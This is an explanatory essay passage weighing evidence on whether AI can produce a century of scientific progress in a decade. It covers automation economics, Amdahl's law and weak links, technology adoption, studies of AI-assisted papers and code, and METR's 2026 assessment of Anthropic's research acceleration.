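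In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to matter more than the last, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their finding is good evidence against the claim that self-sustaining acceleration has clearly begun, but weak evidence about the next few years.

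Their model can also show why full automation matters so much to Hinton and colleagues. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the effect of better AI on research effort depends on AI's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on the trade-off between the ability of AI systems and their number, which implies that one extra point of ability is worth the same as having 15% to 30% more AI researchers.

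If AI researchers took up the whole budget, each point would therefore raise research effort by 15% to 30%, which reaches or exceeds the threshold. But by one estimate, researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing advanced models. If AI researchers replaced all the human ones but took up the same third of the budget, each point would raise research effort by 5% to 10%. AI could then do all of the thinking in AI research without setting off an acceleration, because much of the remaining cost is for computing power, including what experiments need.

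Other feedback loops could make up the difference. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Cunningham and colleagues leave these economic loops out of their main calculation because the larger ones work more slowly. The economic loops would make it easier for progress to sustain itself.

Even a strong feedback loop in AI research would not necessarily speed up other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities needed to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities useful in the rest of the economy. Computers can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI can practise on such problems repeatedly, but it gets far less practice at judging which disease mechanism to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow abilities, with rapid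 advances in mathematics and software alongside slow progress in messier fields. In that case, MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario would overstate how much AI adds to research in general.

### Replacing researchers or assisting them

The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A country of geniuses could run whole research projects without outside help, whereas a brilliant assistant still has to wait for the person in charge.

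The argument for a century in a decade depends most on this difference. Suppose a research project consists of many necessary tasks, and AI does some of them instantly and for free. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, they can complete at most ten times as many projects as before, however fast or numerous the AI systems become. After that tenfold increase, research effort grows only as fast as the number of people.

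The idea production function shows how much such a ceiling would limit progress. Suppose that *λ* is 1, the value most favourable to the argument, and that AI takes over its share of the work at once. If people still do 10% of the work, effort jumps tenfold, which as before brings a little over 40 years' worth of progress in the first decade. If they still do 5%, the decade brings about 60 years' worth. A full century's worth would require a 109-fold jump in effort, so people would have to do less than 1% of the work. With a *λ* of 0.75, they would have to do less than half a percent.

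The 25-fold yearly growth rate carries over to total research effort only if AI can do everything that researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse's definitions make this premise easy to miss, because they describe AI and human research effort as equal when AI contributes as much as a second workforce of the same size would. AI could reach that point by taking over half of every researcher's tasks, but research effort would then double and stop growing, because the other half would still need people. If AI could do all of the tasks, its contribution would keep growing past that point with the number and ability of AI systems.

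They also say that by then AI systems would be able to do almost all of the thinking that research needs. But a great deal depends on what thinking the AI systems still couldn't do.

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has sped up one task in biology far more than it has sped up the whole field. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one year. But knowing a protein's structure is only one step in understanding a disease or designing a drug. As they acknowledge, researchers still need experiments to learn some details that matter for how a drug works.

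Economists were studying this question before today's language models existed. Cunningham and colleagues trace their subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived the conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the outcome depends on whether AI's improvement of itself outweighs diminishing returns. It also depends on whether any essential work still needs people, because such work limits how much AI's improvement can add to research.

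The assumption that every task is necessary may be too strict. AI systems doing research with plenty of time could find a way around a task they can't do, much as a simulation sometimes replaces an experiment. People would also move into the remaining work, and companies would have a strong reason to automate it. A ceiling set by AI's current abilities can therefore rise quickly.

The figures that Hinton and colleagues cite for AI research are evidence both for and against a large speedup. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, the AI systems' work would raise research effort by at most 35%. But their share had risen from 1% in five months.

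## The case that experiments and institutions will hold AI-driven research back

Even if an AI system designs a drug in an afternoon, doctors must still find patients, treat them and watch for side effects before a regulator will approve it. People who expect such steps to hold research back mostly accept that AI will keep improving quickly. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economist Charles Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects it to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

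### The speed limit on a project

Suppose AI makes part of a project *k* times as fast, that this part used to take up a share *f* of the project's time, and that everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *k* is 100, the project is about 2.5 times as fast when *f* is 0.6 and about 17 times as fast when *f* is 0.95. When *f* is 0.6, even an infinitely fast AI would hardly speed the project up further, because the other steps still take 40% of the original time. As with work that only people can do, a tenfold gain requires the steps that AI doesn't speed up to take less than a tenth of the original time.

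Many steps in research are hard to speed up. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman says that in ordinary laboratory work, experiments fail, supplies take time to arrive, and researchers wait for ethics approval, access to data, new staff and peer review. A new industrial process may need a pilot plant, and engineers usually want results from it before they build a full-sized one.

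Clinical trials also add delays. Asimov Press's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that patients' bodies need time to metabolise a drug and develop side effects. It compares drug development to housing, where an architect can use AI to draw better floor plans but still has to deal with planning rules and objections from neighbours.

A government can shorten an approval process by changing its rules, but it can't make a side effect that takes two years to develop appear in a week. Companies can, however, run many trials at once, and the formula gives the time one project takes, not the number of projects that finish each year. Suppose every drug needs six years of trials and AI lets companies start ten times as many trials (both figures are invented). Drugs would arrive at the old rate for six years and at ten times that rate afterward, so the first decade would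 bring as many new drugs as 46 years at the old rate.

Experiments can't run side by side when each one depends on the result of the last. If each takes six years, researchers can finish only one in a decade, however many AI systems are working on the problem.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues against MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment.

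In his model, a field's rate of progress is an average of how well researchers perform each task, so AI's effect depends on which kind of average is right. Suppose a field has two equally important tasks, both performed at a level of 1, and AI makes one infinitely productive. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest values, rises only from 1 to 2.

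Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of fields, which found that the typical field was close to the harmonic mean. The study compared people working in teams, so its result may not apply to machines. Jones also says that inverting the matrix for one of his large statistical analyses would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but that economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

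Whether AI could bring a century of progress in a decade depends heavily on the choice of average. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's weights of 70% for thought and 30% for physical inputs, but a harmonic mean, unlimited thought would multiply research effort by at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. If physical inputs keep growing at 4% a year and *λ* is 1, the first decade would bring about 24 years' worth of progress. To get a century's worth, laboratories would also need an immediate 33-fold increase in physical inputs.

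Laboratories could get some of that increase by moving money. Jones assumes that they spend the savings from one task on the others. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, removing those costs makes research 1.5 times as fast. Spending the savings on the remaining tasks speeds those up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. But if AI can improve only half of what the machines do, because the rest depends on equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the total is only 1.44. These figures assume that extra money makes the remaining tasks proportionally faster, which may be true of preparing samples but not of waiting for side effects.

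In this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold speedup, AI has to take over about half of the tasks human researchers now do, even if the machines are infinitely productive. If AI does 90% of them, research could become 225 times as fast, but that figure assumes every microscope and accelerator becomes infinitely productive too. If half of the spending on machines goes on equipment that AI can't improve, the same formula gives only an 18-fold speedup.

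Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weak-link argument to the whole economy. They estimate that about 87% of the growth in American total factor productivity (TFP) from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines used for tasks already automated. Most of the gains from automation therefore came from giving machines more tasks.

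Jones and Tonetti find that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead improved like the computer industry, incomes would become infinite around 2060, but growth would explode only once AI had automated the last weak links. They call these results preliminary. They relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in the past, a measurement they describe as heroic.

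Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement over growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. The two sides also disagree about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner.

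Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is much lower. Jones and Tonetti report that he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. It is too early to tell which estimate is closer, because after two years AI would have raised TFP by less than 0.2% on Acemoglu's estimate and by 1.4% on theirs, and a recession can easily hide that difference. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI changes how scientists make discoveries, so even if his estimate is right about the economy, we may not learn much from it about the speed of discovery.

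Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harm. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link in a chain can be very harmful. Someone could cause such harm with an AI system that is superhuman only at software, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people to adopt those products. They expect each to move at its own pace and the large effects on society to take decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of language models, which companies have turned into coding tools that people can use to make their own simple apps.

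Adoption is slow partly because organisations and laws have to change, not just individual habits. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it have become obvious. They don't expect self-improving AI to remove such limits, because many of them lie outside the AI system.

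Testing also slows the step from invention to product. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how developers of self-driving cars have to test them in real conditions to find out how they fail, while the public may not want to take part. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development goes back twenty years, with AlphaZero, an AI system that surpassed every human chess player after three hours of training against itself. Some research is just as slow to test. A new battery, for instance, has to go through many charging cycles before anyone knows how long it lasts.

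Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, collected adoption records for 130 technologies and analysed the 112 with good enough data. The median time for a technology to rise from 10% to 90% of its eventual level of use in a country was 27.5 years. Newer technologies spread faster, with the time falling from 44 years for those first sold in 1743 to 7.2 years for those first sold in 2011. Small, cheap and simple technologies also spread faster than large, expensive and complex ones.

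The figure of 7.2 years is probably too low. A technology first sold in 2011 that will take 27 years to spread hasn't had time to do so, so the recent data are likely to over-represent fast ones. Greene and colleagues also acknowledge that their data over-represent technologies that succeeded. No combination of characteristics they tried explained more than 32% of the variation in speed, so these averages are a poor guide to any one technology.

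Slow adoption is strong evidence that AI's economic benefits will take time, but weaker evidence that discovery will be slow. Research software is cheap and easy to copy, so laboratories could adopt it much faster than a country can replace its power stations. A weapon can also become dangerous before it reaches 90% of its potential users.

### More papers and less understanding

AI could also make research less effective. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that the number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the pace of progress stayed constant or even slowed. One piece of evidence is that Nobel prizes have gone to older work over time. About 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 had appeared in the previous twenty years, compared with only half in 2015.

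They doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains most of the slowdown, because new fields such as molecular biology bring new ones. They suspect that the number of papers is part of the cause. Scientists have time to read only a few of them, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and unusual ideas go unnoticed. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which discourages risky projects. If this is right, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed up progress, because it would not give scientists more time to read or more reason to take risks.

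AI can also spread errors. Narayanan and Kapoor found that faulty use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They also cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. A model can make accurate predictions and still be wrong about how the world works. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits.

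The evidence of a slowdown is weaker than the evidence of growth in papers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the Nobel figures could mean that committees take longer to recognise important work. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum thread about the essay, objects that the essay and AI companies' predictions are about different things. The predictions concern much more capable future systems, while most of the essay's evidence comes from scientists using existing tools.

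The toll-booth argument also depends on people reading the papers and competing for jobs. A company that uses AI to develop a better battery doesn't need other scientists to cite the work, and it will find out if the battery fails. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could also help find errors, but they think journals and funders would have to reward that work. Their argument is much more convincing where AI helps academics produce papers than where AI runs whole projects and tests the results.

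### Replies from those who expect rapid progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the slowest fields don't set the average pace of progress. Even if medicine and high-energy physics stood still, they argue, rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could bring a century's worth of progress in a decade.

This is compatible with the speed-limit formula, which applies to the steps within a project. If slow experiments limit half of all fields to a twofold speedup and the other half become 25 times as fast, the average speedup is 13.5-fold, even though the formula holds for every project in the slow fields.

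Benjamin Jones answers that fields also depend on one another. A cure for cancer improves people's lives less if they still get heart disease and dementia. He therefore expects a "double bottleneck", first within each field and then across the economy. Taking the harmonic mean across the same two groups of fields gives a 3.7-fold speedup.

The ordinary average is right for estimating the number of discoveries, and something closer to the harmonic mean is right for estimating their effect on health or income. Neither average matters much for a dangerous technology that depends on a single fast-moving field.

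But a century of progress confined to mathematics and software would look very different from the last one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own list of what the world gained between 1925 and 2025 includes penicillin, jet aircraft, nuclear power and high-yield crops, all of which took a great deal of physical work.

One reply is that AI will improve the design of experiments and simulations, which would shrink the share of a project's time that AI can't speed up. If experiments hold research back, it becomes worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful ones. Simulations could replace others, in fields from materials science to the study of how drugs move through the body. Suppose experiments take 40% of a project's time and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. If better design then cuts the time spent on experiments by three-quarters, the overall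 speedup rises from 2.5-fold to more than ninefold. But researchers need physical data to know whether a simulation is accurate, and those data are scarcest for the newest problems.

Finally, AI could increase the number of experiments that laboratories run, first by directing people and later by directing robots. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, but they expected better AI to improve the robots' control and mass production to make them cheaper. They accept that growth would start slowly, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated robots.

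Assuming the harmonic mean, unlimited thought, a *λ* of 1 and a steady build-up of physical inputs such as laboratories and robots, a century of progress in a decade would require those inputs to double about every 15 months. Solar power, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use as an example of a technology that spread as it got cheaper, has grown more than 100,000-fold since 1976, doubling about every three years. Laboratories and their robots would therefore have to grow more than twice as fast as solar power has. The required growth would be slower if thought can replace more of the physical work than the harmonic mean allows.

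### Measurements that would decide between the views

Jones proposes measuring the share of research tasks that AI can do, how much more cheaply it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit progress. Researchers could estimate the last by changing the resources for one task and measuring how much the final result improves. He gives the example of PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 smaller tasks, and the best AI system could do 21% of them. But machine learning needs much less physical work than most sciences, so we would learn more about bottlenecks from similar tests in chemistry and medicine.

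The table sets out five measurements and what each side should expect if it is right.

| Measurement | If experiments and institutions limit progress | If AI can overcome those limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a project's time that AI doesn't speed up | Stays above a tenth in most fields | Falls below a tenth in many fields |
| Progress in a field after one task becomes far cheaper | Rises a little, then stops rising | Keeps rising as the task gets cheaper |
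| Physical experiments needed for each confirmed result | Hardly change | Fall several-fold |
| Laboratory capacity, including robots | Grows by a few per cent a year | Doubles every year or two |
| Time from a promising drug candidate to approval | Hardly changes | Falls sharply |

Tests of AI's abilities can't settle the dispute on their own, because both sides expect those abilities to grow. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to track when AI agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work, which they regard as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. Once AI is that capable in a field, the time the field's projects take will be much better evidence. If a biology project still takes five years when AI can do all of the analysis and planning, the remaining delay must come from the laboratory or the institutions around it.

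## How much AI has sped up research so far

Scientists who use AI publish more papers, and programmers who use it write far more code. It is much harder to show that discoveries are coming faster. The best evidence comes from mathematics and from AI development, where METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Studies of the laboratory sciences have mostly counted papers and citations, which can rise even if discoveries don't come faster.

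### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, followed scientists before and after they began writing with language models. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn how to recognize machine-written text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted a scientist as a language model user from the first paper whose abstract showed similar word choices to GPT-3.5's.

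Scientists who had started using AI posted more papers than similar scientists who had not: 36% more in an archive for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in one for biology, and 60% more in one for social science and law. The gain was largest for people who were probably writing in a second language. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43% to 89% more, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% more for scientists with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Much of the benefit probably came from faster writing, since faster experiments would help native speakers just as much.

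Even these figures may be too high. The method can identify someone as an AI user only when they submit a paper, so it may pick out people who were having a productive period anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not established cause and effect.

They also found that good prose has become a worse guide to good research. Papers with more complex language were more likely to later appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. This means that some of the extra papers are weak work in polished language, which reviewers now have to read more carefully, though it doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

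*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger difference. The team searched 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, for signs of AI use in the research itself. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations.

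Most of that gap probably reflects who uses AI. Hao and colleagues compared different people, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues compared the same people before and after they started using AI, and found a gain of 36% to 60%. Hao and colleagues report that the advantage remains among scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists can still differ in ambition, funding or access to data, any of which could lead someone both to take up AI and to publish more. The two studies also cover different tools, since most of the AI in Hao and colleagues' sample was older machine learning for analysing data.

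### Whether the extra papers contain more discoveries

Hao and colleagues also measured the range of topics the papers covered. They used a language model to map the papers, with those on similar subjects close together, and then measured how widely a batch of papers spread out. Papers that used AI were 4.63% less spread out than papers that didn't. Their range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the subfields. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which suggests that scientists use it more to work through established problems than to open new ones.

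The paper's abstract describes this as a contraction of science as a whole, but the study compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the sample, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by anything close to 4.63%. They could do so in future, because their share is growing fast.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that used AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and received more citations in both the short and the long run. The results depended on how scientists used AI, and papers that adapted it closely to their own field had high novelty and many citations. These findings are compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because papers can each combine ideas in a new way while covering the same few areas. Both studies rely on indirect measures, though. A citation shows that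 other scientists noticed a paper, but they may have noticed it because AI is fashionable.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a break in long-run research trends after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One might expect such a break if AI had transformed research by 2025. The study covers the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds clear traces of AI in their wording. Of 14,484 common words, 796 surged after 2022, including "underscore" and "establish", while plain words such as "good" and "happen" declined. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply.

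Most other trends continued as before. Papers kept gaining authors and technical vocabulary at about the old rate. The range of topics hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It shrank in computer science, but that began well before 2022. In the health and life sciences, the range appeared to shrink, mostly because standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions made the papers look more alike.

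The number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster after 2022, which Bekkerman and colleagues attribute to language models. Growth in mathematics was marginal outside Asia. Output in the health and life sciences jumped in 2023, but they think this was mostly a recovery from pandemic disruption.

This is good evidence that AI had not changed how scientists write up their work, apart from some of the words they use. It is weaker evidence about whether AI sped up discovery, because a paper can report a result that took half as long to find and still have the usual sections, references and number of authors. The data also stop in 2025, so they don't cover the AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that companies introduced in 2026.

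### More code but fewer extra products

Software is a useful comparison because researchers can count what happens at each stage of production, which they can seldom do in science. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't.

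Commits, the sets of changes that a developer saves, rose further with each successive tool. Autocomplete raised them by 40%. With agents that work alongside a developer, the total gain reached 140%, and with agents that work alone it reached 180%. The table adds figures for other stages from MIT Sloan's and Quartz's accounts of the study (2026).

| Stage | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +741% |
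| Commits | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +20% or +30% |
| Total use of apps | No increase |

Quartz gives 20% for releases, and MIT Sloan gives 30%. The first two rows imply that the average commit became about three times as long. The last row comes from a separate check of four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose moderately.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, in this case the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones uses for research corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. If two tasks are equally important and AI becomes infinitely productive at one of them, output doubles with an elasticity of 0.5 but rises by only 26% with an elasticity of 0.25.

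So in software, at least, weak links seem to limit gains even more than Jones assumed. But the elasticity reflects current tools and habits, and could rise if AI learns to review and test code as well as write it. The lack of any increase in total app use is weaker evidence, because people have limited time for apps and a better app may simply take users from another one.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become Anthropic's bottleneck, because people can't check code as fast as AI writes it. Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

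### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's figures show a large increase in AI activity. Before June 2026, its agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000 worth.

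OpenAI's research effort would have roughly quadrupled if an agent's day were worth as much as a researcher's. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure behind this estimate measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent may spend hours on an approach that a good researcher would have rejected in minutes.

The figures on finished tasks are more informative. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving those out may overstate the agents' success, because research often has an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

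Researchers at OpenAI also ran more experiments each, reaching a record in August. The company notes that it had much more computing power by then, so AI may not explain the whole increase. Researchers also ask colleagues for technical help less often now, which is better evidence that AI removed a delay. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

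OpenAI does not claim that research as a whole has sped up by as much as any of these numbers. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. It also says computing power may limit progress more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

Anthropic's staff give the highest estimates. In informal polls during METR's investigation, those who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for an older model.

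People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks and were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen subset. Dubach recounts that they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps today, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own impressions.

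In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a report on the risks of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people took part and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

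Large gains for individuals can also produce only a small gain for the company. Each programmer may finish 12 times as many small tasks, including many that nobody would have bothered with before, while an important training run takes as long as it did before.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They published their findings on 5 November.

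METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

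By METR's interpretation, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. Comparing how long similar gains took is much closer to what people mean by faster progress than measuring the output of papers or code.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, AI contributed about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in pace, and without it models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before instead of 1.9 times. AI therefore made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of 1.2 to 2.1 times.

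METR acknowledges two reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at other work. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Progress can also become nearly twice as fast without AI's help. The best score on Epoch's public index began rising about 90% faster in 2024, when AI systems could do very little research by themselves. A new training method could have the same effect at Anthropic now. METR's argument that AI caused most of the recent acceleration therefore depends on its evidence about what happened inside the company, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

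Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the findings came out, and investors might welcome news that its research had sped up. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He defends the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

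### Why public results look different

The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that AI's ability to improve itself would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to become self-sustaining. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be about two to four times as strong. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating and argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process.

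METR's findings, published after Naam wrote, weaken his claim that nothing had accelerated, but not his argument about diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each further gain takes more resources than the last. They estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Even if they are right, AI can double the pace of research for a while.

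People disagree partly because they can see different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one can argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That is much harder to argue with the unreleased models included. Anthropic had published an estimated acceleration of about 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

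Many well-informed people had expected less. In May, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

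Epoch's public index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It may show no second acceleration because the newest models haven't been released. But the index also tracks the best model from any company, and Anthropic could have improved faster than that partly by catching up with its rivals. If the best models in the industry are now improving 1.9 times as fast, the index should rise by about 13 points in six months, instead of seven, as companies release their newer models.

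### Whether the speedup will level off

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much a bottleneck would limit the speedup. Suppose AI makes Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive but doesn't shorten the rest of the process, such as the time experiments spend running on chips. If the overall speedup is 1.6-fold, staff work used to account for about 41% of the time that progress took, and the speedup could never exceed about 1.7, however good AI became at that work. If staff are only four times as productive, their work used to account for about half the time, and the limit is about 2.

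People who expect bottlenecks to hold AI back should therefore expect the speedup from AI at Anthropic to level off at around two times, unless AI also takes over or shortens the steps that now limit it. Better AI might, for instance, choose experiments so well that the company needs far fewer of them. If the speedup reaches three or four times within a year or two, the limit estimated from these figures was too low.

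METR heard that most research progress at Anthropic still comes from people working with AI's help, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish has promised a report on where Anthropic stands against that policy.

A century of progress in a decade would require research to go ten times faster on average, across much more of science than AI development alone, so even a lasting doubling of speed would fall far short.

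### Mathematics and the laboratory

The most striking single case is in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, points out that AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute listed in 2000, offering $1 million for each. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of them.

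Patel treats the new solution as correct, but the institute doesn't award a prize until at least two years after publication, to give other mathematicians time to find mistakes. If the proof holds up, a model will have done in four days what mathematicians had failed to do in decades. That would be strong evidence that AI can shorten the work on one problem, but much weaker evidence about the average gap between discoveries. Two solutions in 26 years are too few to estimate a rate, and the 88 hours don't include the years people spent developing the model.

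Patel expects AI research to go the same way because he thinks it also has many overlooked opportunities that persistent work can find. The comparison suits the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly, but is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only by training a large model, which takes many chips however clever the idea is.

Laboratory science, unlike mathematics, depends on experimental data. Even AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from ones that scientists had already determined, which fits Hao and colleagues' finding that AI use concentrates where data are plentiful. In fields without such data, researchers have to do the experiments before they can train a similar model.

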